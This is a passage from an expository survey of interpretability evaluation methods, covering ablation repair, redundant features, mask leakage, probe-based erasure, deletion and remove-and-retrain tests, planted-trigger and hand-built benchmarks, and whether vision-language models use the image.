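They also tested whether the heads they found were responsible for the repair. After removing the main heads, they froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original activity to keep them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Scores and measured repair were positively related in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

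### Repair or a counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that many of the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component. Removing that component also ends the counteraction, which looks like repair.

They tested this on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that four language models had to judge. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these core neurons to intermediate values:

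a(λ) = m − λΔ / 2

Here m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron is set to the midpoint, and −1 when it is set to its value on the other statement.

An ordinary ablation can fall anywhere on this scale. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3, Δ is −2 and a(λ) = 3 + λ. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3, far beyond the false statement's λ = −1. If the two values were 3 and −3, zero would be the midpoint, λ = 0.

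For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

contribution of r = own + γλ

The constant "own" does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. If the slope is negative, r is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core signal weakens; if it is positive, r is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

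The shape of the response is what separates this account from one in which backups switch on. In the following invented example, the later component's contribution rises by 2 either way when the core signal disappears:

| Later component | Full core signal | Half the signal | No core signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on late | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A normal ablation compares only the first and last columns, so it cannot distinguish the two. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. This counts against a sudden switch, but they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. Most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

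On GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The findings of Gong and colleagues are consistent with this. The backups were already active as a group, contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and they responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed. But removing one, two or three whole heads is too coarse to distinguish a line from a series of switches.

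The two methods would not always identify the same components. Conditional co-ablation detects effects that grow in size, whatever their direction. If a head's contribution goes from −2 to −0.5, it opposes the answer by 1.5 less, but its effect has shrunk in size. The head would therefore get a low co-ablation score, even though it counts as compensating under the dose account.

The accounts also differ on what an ablation measures. Suppose a component adds 5 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 3. If a backup switched on and added 2, the ablation underestimated what the component did in the normal run. If a counterweight had been subtracting 2 all along and stopped when the component was removed, the component's true net effect is 3, and the ablation measured it correctly.

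### Removing features together

The usual way to handle redundancy is to remove the redundant parts together. If deleting either of two parts alone leaves the answer unchanged but deleting both changes it, the answer depends on what the two parts have in common. The investigator must first find the parts that repeat the same information. Yuan and colleagues automated this search with a vision-language model, which wrote down the fact in the marked region and then checked whether other regions stated the same fact.

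Masking the regions that the detector accepted as copies lowered the survival rate from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. This was 78% of the reduction achieved by masking every annotated instance. Masking random blocks of the same size along with the marked region changed survival by less than 5 points, so the larger masked area does not explain the drop. However, the detector found only 55% of the pages with copies. A simpler rule, which masked every block containing a key number or phrase, lowered survival further but covered three times the area. Only 27% of the extra blocks it masked were real copies, because a number such as 41% can appear in several unrelated places.

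When the copies cannot be found in advance, the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group. If four sentences in a text repeat a fact, the answer changes only when all four are removed. A text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 9 quadrillion groups of 11, the number of main heads and known backups in the Mary and John example.

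Conditional co-ablation needs far fewer tests because it starts with the main heads. It takes two runs for each of the other 141 heads, plus two shared runs, for a total of 284 per prompt. But the investigator must already know the main heads, and the method fails if two backups can each take over completely. Removing either one then leaves the other, so both score zero. Similarly, if three sentences give the year, deleting sentence A and then testing the others one at a time shows no effect.

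Keeping one sentence at a time and deleting all the others makes complete copies easier to find. For 100 sentences, this takes 100 runs and finds every sentence that is enough by itself, however many there are. It misses facts that need two sentences, as in the bridge and flood example. Finding those by keeping two sentences at a time takes 4,950 runs.

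## Removals that leave the information in place

The answer to the bridge question stays the same when one sentence is removed because another sentence repeats the year. An answer can also stay the same without a second copy, because the edit left the information in another form. The outline of a grey patch can show what the patch covers, and neighbouring pixels can show most of what a missing pixel contained. Inside a network, earlier layers may already have passed the information to other positions or stored it along several directions.

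### The outline of a mask

Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and an investigator covers the object with grey. The position of the grey area still shows which side the object was on. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce a problem they call class information leakage.

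One experiment measured how much masks reveal about an image's class, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Attribution methods produced masks marking the most important pixels of each photograph, and a new classifier learned to name the class from the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs.

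That classifier had learned to get information from masks, which a model trained on ordinary photographs may be unable to do. The leak is therefore most serious in tests that retrain the model on altered pictures. But ordinary models can recognise a silhouette, so *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) recommends rectangular boxes over exact outlines.

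A model can use the outline only if it can tell which pixels are replacements. With a constant colour, a small network that Rong and colleagues trained for this purpose almost never made a mistake. They then estimated each missing pixel from its eight neighbours and added a little noise:

missing pixel = ⅙ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

This made the replaced pixels much harder to spot, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the method to limit leakage. Like inpainting, though, the method restores whatever can be predicted from the neighbouring pixels.

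### Correlated pixels

A pixel's value can largely be predicted from its neighbours. In CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours, so a single neighbour accounts for 79% of a pixel's variance. Deleting scattered pixels therefore removes much less information than one would expect from the number deleted.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how much the arrangement matters. They deleted part of every photograph in a collection of 200 bird species, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, in both cases chosen at random. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs and measured its accuracy:

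| Share of the picture deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The scattered deletion removed nine-tenths of the pixels but left enough to identify most of the birds. The original classifier might not have been able to identify them, since it had never seen such pictures. But if its output had stayed the same, the investigator could not have concluded that the classifier works without the deleted content.

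### Information that has already moved

In a transformer, each layer passes information between positions in the input, so a removal at a late layer may come after the information has already reached other positions. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a request was safe given a picture. In one pair, the picture shows a railing at a cliff edge and the request is either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?". They copied the activity at chosen positions from the run with the safe request into the run with the unsafe one, one layer at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "safe".

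Copying the activity at the changed word affected the verdict only in early layers. In middle layers, the information that determined the verdict was in the text after that word, and in later layers it was at the final position of the input. An investigator who edited only the changed word's position in a late layer would see almost no effect, even though the verdict must depend on that word because the two inputs differ in nothing else.

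How early a removal must happen to be effective depends on the task. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that when a model judged where one object was relative to another, the visual information moved to the positions of the question's words in the middle layers. After that, changing the activity at the image positions had no effect. When the model named an object, changes at the image positions continued to affect the answer, and changes at the text positions had no effect at any layer. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the route through the text.

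The same mixing happens within a picture. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision transformer's features for one part of an object describe only that part. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as wing colour from the features of a single part, then measured how much higher the score was for the right part than the average for the wrong parts. For DINOv3 on photographs of faces, the difference was only 0.036 when the network processed the whole picture before they isolated each part, compared with 0.266 when they kept the parts separate from the first layer on.

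On birds, the two figures were 0.019 and 0.070. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to real correlations, such as the one between the colours of a bird's head and wings. Deleting the wing's features at the last layer would therefore leave much of the information about the wing in the head's features. Removing the wing from the input stops the network from passing information from the wing into the head's features, but the head's colours are still correlated with the wing's.

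### Refitting the probe

Information can also remain at the same layer and position, along a different direction. Researchers often test whether a network uses a variable by first training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the variable from the network's activations. The probe finds a direction w, of length 1, along which the activations h differ with the variable. The researchers then delete that direction while the network runs:

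h′ = h − (h · w)w

If a network still performs its task after researchers edit its activations to remove a variable, they conclude that it did not need the variable. This inference assumes that the edit removed the variable. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested that assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five types to track one of three things as they read a sequence: whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (parity), how deeply the brackets were nested, or the combined result of a series of permutations. There were four training runs for each type and task. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy after the deletion was within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy before it. For example, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after in a transformer tracking brackets, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba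 network tracking parity.

Jiang explains the result with an example that has two coordinates. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose the network stores it twice:

h = (y, y)

If the probe reads the first coordinate, then w = (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now reads 0 whatever y is, but a new probe can recover y without error from the second coordinate. The network's task accuracy collapses if its remaining layers also read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second, although y is still present in both cases.

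The outcome depends on which direction the probe learned. A probe that weighted both coordinates equally would have w = (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction would leave (0, 0), which removes y completely. The success of the new probes shows that the deletions in Jiang's networks did not remove the information completely.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in task accuracy nor a drop near zero shows whether a network needed the variable. The argument is stronger for drops near zero than for large ones. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, while deleting random directions that carried about as much activity barely reduced it. Such a drop shows that the output depends on the probe's direction, but not that the network would fail if the variable were unavailable in every form.

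### Erasing every readable direction

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion until nothing readable is left:

1. Train a probe for the variable.
2. Delete the direction it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new probe does no better than chance.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced the method as a way to remove protected attributes, and warned that a new classifier can often still recover the attribute after one deletion. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to test what a model relies on, by erasing a property and measuring how the model's behaviour changed.

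Erasing word class (noun, verb and so on) from the final layer of the language model BERT lowered its accuracy at predicting visible words from 94% to 62%. Deleting as many random directions as the erasure had removed lowered it only to 90%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this property did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. A property can therefore be easy to read from a layer without contributing to the output from there.

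Jiang used the same erasure and compared it with deleting random subspaces of equal size. Because tasks differ in how often a guess is right, the results are relative drops:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On a yes-or-no task, for instance, a fall from 98% to 64% is a relative drop of 0.34 / 0.48, or 0.71. For two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned to track parity, the average relative drops were:

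| Model | One probe direction | Up to 256 probe directions | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

The single-direction test would have suggested that neither model needed the parity information, but the full erasure reversed that conclusion. The single-direction test was also flawed for Mamba because the probe's direction carried no more of the activity than a random direction, so deleting it removed very little.

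Jiang deleted 23 directions from one layer of a small Mamba network that tracked parity. A new probe for parity at that layer then scored 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the network still tracked parity as well as before. It could evidently do the task without a linearly readable copy of the parity at that layer.

These are small models, with at most 160 million parameters in the erasure tests, and results varied widely between training runs. The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds. The random subspaces match the erased ones in number of directions but not in the amount of activity removed. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and a network may store a variable in a form that only a more complex classifier can detect.

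### The recovery check

Before treating an unchanged output as evidence that a model doesn't rely on some information, an investigator should check that the information can't be recovered from the edited data. They can do this by training a new classifier on the edited data to predict what the edit was meant to remove. If the information is gone, the classifier's accuracy should be close to what it would get by always guessing the most common answer.

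If a classifier can still recover the removed information much better than chance, the edit failed, and an unchanged output doesn't show that the model works without that information. Failure to recover it is weaker evidence that the edit worked, because a more capable classifier might succeed. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of the same network can also recover the information. After they erased word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, new classifiers trained on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. A check on an internal edit should therefore cover the later layers too.

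For images, the equivalent is to train one classifier on the altered pictures, to detect content that survives in the visible pixels, and another on the masks alone, to detect outlines that reveal the class.

For text, a language model can test whether the context still supplies a deleted word by trying to predict it. BERT restored about 57% of hidden words exactly, with rates of 82% for determiners such as "the", 43% for nouns and 40% for numerals. Deleting a year therefore usually removes more information than deleting a "the", which the context mostly supplies. If the deleted passage matters only because it answers a question, a more direct test is whether a second model can still answer that question from the remaining text.

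For tables, the investigator tries to predict the deleted column from the others. In the earlier near-copy example, x2 predicts x1 correctly in 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. If a lender's decisions stay the same after an auditor blanks out gender, the auditor should check whether occupation and the other remaining columns still predict gender.

### Erasures that remove too much

A thorough erasure carries the opposite risk, because it can damage information that the investigator meant to keep. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with two more economical methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, running from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe can read about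 the property. When they erased each word's grammatical role, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to the following levels:

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

All three methods reduced a new probe to roughly the level of guessing, yet the model's accuracy fell by anywhere from 7 to 85 points. Most of the damage from the iterative method must therefore have come from losing other information. Its control was uninformative because removing 779 random directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions, leaves nothing for the model to use. Jiang had a milder form of this problem on the bracket task, where deleting 256 random directions, a third of the layer, lowered Pythia's relative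 accuracy by 0.42.

As another control, Elazar and colleagues give the erased labels back to the model and retrain its last step. If the removal erased only the intended property, accuracy should recover. In the repeated experiment, it recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after the iterative method.

Even a precise method also removes information correlated with its target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes this as a general problem with linear erasure, and *MANCE* (2026) tries to reduce it by keeping the edited activations close to naturally occurring ones. Edits to the input involve the same trade-off, since dropping every column that predicts gender may also remove income. A drop in accuracy therefore needs a matched control. If the output stays the same even after an erasure that removed too much, that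 is stronger evidence that the model doesn't need the feature.

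## Testing the importance scores themselves

Researchers rarely know in advance what a model relies on, so they usually test importance scores by perturbing the input again. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how fast the output falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest and plots the probability of the original class. A good map makes the curve drop early, which leaves a small area under it. The insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the curve rise early and produces a large area.

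Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches, and a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Covering the face with grey lowers this probability by 0.5, the body by 0.2, the grass by 0.1 and the sky by 0. Covering several patches at once lowers it by the sum of their individual effects.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
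| Sky, grass, body, face | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The insertion test starts at 0.1. Adding the face first gives 0.6, and adding the remaining patches one at a time gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. These are the numbers in the second row read from right to left, so if both tests use the same replacement, insertion is the same as removing the least important patches first.

The two tests can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It argues for deletion because the first altered pictures are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary black picture. Researchers also choose how many pixels to change. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50%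 of the pixels.

### Grading grey patches with grey patches

A leave-one-out map made by greying out patches ranks the patches by the same drops in output that a grey deletion test measures. If the effects add up, as in the example, no other order can produce a smaller area, so the map is certain to get the best possible score.

Now suppose someone makes a second map by inpainting. The generator can paint a plausible face onto the dog's body but cannot restore the body from the face, so replacing the face costs only 0.2 and replacing the body costs 0.5. The deletion areas are:

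| | Tested with grey | Tested with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with grey | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Map made with inpainting | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Each map wins the test that uses its own replacement, and neither result shows which map describes the classifier better.

Blücher and colleagues looked for a grading method that depends less on the replacement. They ranked several attribution methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two networks. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important patches first and 23 when they removed the least important first, so anyone promoting a method could pick a set-up in which it ranks first.

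Much of the disagreement comes from how well a random order does. With a destructive replacement, the probability collapses whatever the order, so a good map has little room to make it fall faster. With a gentle replacement, the probability stays high in any order, so there is little room to preserve it better. Let R be the area for a random order, D the area when the most important patches go first, and L the area when the least important go first. A map can beat the random order in two ways:

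gain from removing the most important first = R − D

gain from removing the least important first = L − R

The sum of the two gains is L − D, which no longer contains R. For the grey map in the example, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Across the 40 set-ups, this measure produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of one method's score fell from about 0.011 to 0.0005.

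A consistent ranking can still be wrong, and importance scores still have an advantage on the new measure when they are computed with the same replacement used to test them. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four replacements and tested each set with all four. On the combined measure, the matching replacement did best in three of the four tests, beating the worst mismatch by 0.04 to 0.07, and lost the fourth by 0.0015.

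Matching alone did not determine the ranking, however. In the final comparison, even the worst set of Shapley values scored 0.40. Leave-one-out scored 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network in a single pass.

### Removing and retraining

A classifier can also fail a deletion test because the altered pictures are off-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address this with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

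1. Make a heat map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the map.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why they retrain networks after replacing pixels. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information about their class. In tests with retraining, several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, identified the informative pixels no better than random selection.

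Retraining fixes the mismatch between training and test pictures, but it also changes the model under test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. ROAR can therefore penalise a correct map if the new model learns from a near-copy of the feature the map marks.

A simulation meant to support ROAR shows the same difficulty. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and removed the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

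Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as a false result, but the original model does depend on the twelve features. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance in different amounts, and the fitted linear model uses the twelve to cancel it out of the other four. Without them, the disturbance swamps the signal. ROAR correctly identifies which features are informative about the label, but it does not detect that the original model depends on the twelve.

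Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason a reasonable map can fail. Part of an object can get a negative score because it is stronger evidence for a rival class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so this part stays in the picture and the new model can learn to recognise the object from it. In a photograph of a kite (the bird), parts of it were still visible after ROAR had removed 90% of the pixels.

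To fix this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. In one version, they retrain only the network's last layer, which keeps the test closer to the original model and makes it about 100 times faster. With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR ranked three gradient-based methods below random on three small datasets, while the new tests consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first.

Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests because theory predicts that Integrated Gradients should do best. That reasoning is circular, because the tests are supposed to show which method is best. When they moved to a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random.

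### Better scores from blurred maps

Zhang and colleagues noticed that methods with smooth maps did slightly better than theirs on ROAR. When they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. Song and colleagues turned this observation into a test of ROAR. They post-processed heat maps without looking at the model or the photograph, which cannot add information about the model. In symbols:

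I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here X is the picture, A is its heat map, and k is the post-processing. Z is the model and the attribution method, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If ROAR measured only what a map reveals about the model, post-processing should not improve the result.

Song and colleagues prove with a two-bit example that ROAR can give a better score to maps that reveal less about the model. Suppose the label always equals the first of two random bits. One model relies on the first bit, and another, badly trained, relies on the second. A correct map marks the bit its model uses. ROAR deletes the marked bit and trains a new model, which gets 50% of the labels right in the first case and 100% in the second, averaging 75%. Now suppose post-processing makes every map mark the first bit. The maps no longer reveal anything about which model they explain,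 but accuracy falls to 50% in both cases, which is a better score under ROAR.

The same thing happened with real images. Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN and the birds of CUB-200. They took nine kinds of heat map, including simple baselines, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. They then repeated the test after blurring each map or after max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. This gave 81 comparisons for each kind of post-processing, each based on the average of five trials:

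| Test | Better result after blurring | Better result after max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD, a variant meant to limit leakage from the mask's shape | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, so the counts show the direction of the effect better than its size. The likely cause is the shape of the deleted area. Blurring joins scattered high scores into solid regions, and deleting those regions removes more information, as the earlier comparison of rectangles and scattered pixels showed. Among the unprocessed maps, a measure of the deleted area's raggedness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

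This correlation does not prove that smooth maps are wrong, since a method that locates whole objects would also produce compact regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting raggedness next to the ROAR result. A stronger control would be a random map with the same raggedness. If a method scores no better than that map, its ROAR result is evidence only that it deletes solid areas.

### Networks with disconnected regions

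Some researchers avoid these problems by building models for which they know part of the correct answer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid. In their DiFull test, the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate output for each, so the other three photographs cannot affect that output. Any credit they receive is a mistake. The score is:

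share of credit in the right place = positive scores in the connected photograph / positive scores in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads credit evenly scores 0.25. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class to catch faulty maps.

Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output at all. Its few mistakes came from squares that overlapped the border between photographs. RISE did poorly, as expected from its formula, which gives a feature with no influence a score equal to the average output instead of zero. Grad-CAM assigned importance to both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the output.

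Occlusion's good result follows almost directly from how Rao and colleagues built the network. The test can detect importance wrongly assigned outside the connected photograph, but not evidence missed within it. A map that assigned all importance to an irrelevant corner of that photograph would still score 1, because nobody knows which parts of it the network relies on.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger gives a more precise answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to misclassify any picture that contained a certain patch. They inserted 64-by-64-pixel patches with blurred edges at random positions in one of every 3,000 training pictures, and changed the labels of those pictures. After training, the network labeled pictures with a smiley patch anywhere in them "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

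They then ran 16 attribution methods on pictures with a trigger and compared each heat map with the trigger's true outline. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the model. A blank map was even harder to beat. Only occlusion, in the form introduced by Zeiler and Fergus, consistently had a smaller average difference per pixel from the true outline than the blank map did.

That comparison heavily penalizes maps with faint noise. The trigger covers about 8% of the picture, so if the true map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.1 has an average error of about 0.09, so it ranks below the blank map, although a person would spot the trigger in it at once.

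Triggers also suit occlusion particularly well. Covering the smiley removes the only cause of the answer "bullfrog", while covering another part of the picture should change little. If the picture had two smileys, both could score close to zero, because covering one leaves the other visible. An auditor would also need a picture that contains the trigger, and Casper and colleagues stress that attribution methods cannot reveal a trigger missing from the available data.

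### Molecular networks with hand-set weights

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) go further and set every weight by hand. Their benchmark has 14 networks, each of which detects one motif (a particular arrangement of atoms) in a molecule. Each network made no mistakes on millions of molecules, so a wrong explanation cannot be blamed on a learned shortcut. The correct map marks every atom in every occurrence of the motif.

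They did not test plain occlusion, but the rule the networks follow shows what it would do. If a molecule contains the motif once and every atom in the motif is needed, removing any of those atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion finds them all. If the molecule contains two separate copies of the motif, every atom scores zero, because removing one atom always leaves at least one copy intact.

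The most accurate method they tested, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, had an average AUC of 0.99 for ranking atoms in the motif above the others. But perfect rankings were less common for large motifs. For the motif that needed the biggest network, the method ranked all the atoms correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules. More samples improved the results, so estimation error was part of the problem. SubgraphX, which looks for an important group of connected atoms, had an average AUC of 0.89.

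Another network shows how removal itself can fail. It detects a fluorine atom and a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen. Its internal representation of oxygen is a list of zeros, the same as that of a masked atom. Masking the oxygen therefore changes nothing, so the oxygen scores zero, even though replacing it with sulphur would stop the network from detecting the carbon-oxygen group. On this network, the average AUC of the sampled Shapley values was only 0.65.

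Matuszek and colleagues also built several networks that detect the same motif in different ways. For one design, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested. For another, which passed redundant signals between neighbouring atoms, it did so in only 7.6% of them. A perturbation method that uses only the outputs gives two networks the same scores if their outputs match on every masked molecule, however differently they compute them.

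### From built-in answers to ordinary models

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a leaderboard. It proves that a method can fail and helps explain why, but doesn't show how often the same failure occurs in trained networks. Planted triggers have a similar limitation because networks tend to learn them unusually strongly. Casper and colleagues also trained their network to respond to ordinary objects, for example by labeling pictures that contain a fork as "cicada". These associations are closer to what networks learn on their own, and they worked in only 31% to 43% of cases.

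In ordinary networks, there is also no clear boundary between correct and incorrect attributions. When Rao and colleagues let all four photographs affect every output, occlusion assigned importance to two dogs of different breeds for one breed's score. This would be an error in the disconnected network, but in the connected one the second dog did influence the score.

When the right answer is built into a test, a method's failure is therefore more informative than its success. A method that assigns importance to a disconnected photograph is definitely wrong, but occlusion's success with the smiley shows only that it can find a single strong cause in one place. The 63.5% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels suggests that ordinary photographs contain much more redundancy. Planting the same trigger twice in some pictures would be a harder test and would let auditors estimate how often occlusion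 misses repeated evidence.

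## Do vision-language models use the image?

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in text. If someone shows it a baseball photograph and asks whether there is a glove, a "yes" could come from the glove, from the players and the field, or from the wording of the question. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tried to separate these sources in seven open models by damaging the picture in several ways. Their main test set was 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The right answer to about half of the 300 questions is "yes".

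### Covering more and more of the picture

In these models, an encoder turns the picture into image tokens, lists of numbers that roughly correspond to small patches, and passes them to a language model. Lan and colleagues deleted image tokens at random. Deleting 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

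They then altered the photographs before the encoder received them. They blackened the top half, or the top half and the bottom-left quarter, or mixed in random noise at a strength of 0.5 or 0.75. Some models can't run without a picture, so the "no image" condition used an all-black picture. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on POPE.

| Model | Original | Half black | Three-quarters black | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 | All black |
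|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 86% | 80% | 93% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 78% | 54% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 72% | 50% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls much less than expected from such severe damage. But accuracy on this test can hardly fall below 50%. In a version that also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA and all three Qwen models answered "no" to every question about the black picture, which is correct for that picture and also for half of the original photographs. Blackening three-quarters of the photograph lowered the seven models' accuracy by 33% to 41% of the difference between each model's score on the original photographs and its score on the black picture.

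The overall figure also doesn't show which kinds of errors the model makes. In the version with "unknown", LLaVA was right 78% of the time with three-quarters of the picture black. It rejected 95% of the absent objects but found only 61% of those present. Results also vary with the strength of the noise. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 7 points at a strength of 0.5 and 36 points at 0.75.

### Masks, boxes and swaps

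Next, Lan and colleagues took photographs that contained the object in the question and removed only that object, in one of three ways. A mask blackens exactly the object's pixels, a box blackens the whole rectangle around it, and a swap uses an image generator to replace it with an unrelated object. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Mask | Box | Swap |
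|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

Qwen3-VL-32B's 90% is weaker evidence than it looks that the model doesn't need the object, because the mask's outline can still show what it covers. A box removes the outline but also covers some of the surroundings, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 90% to 74% comes from each change.

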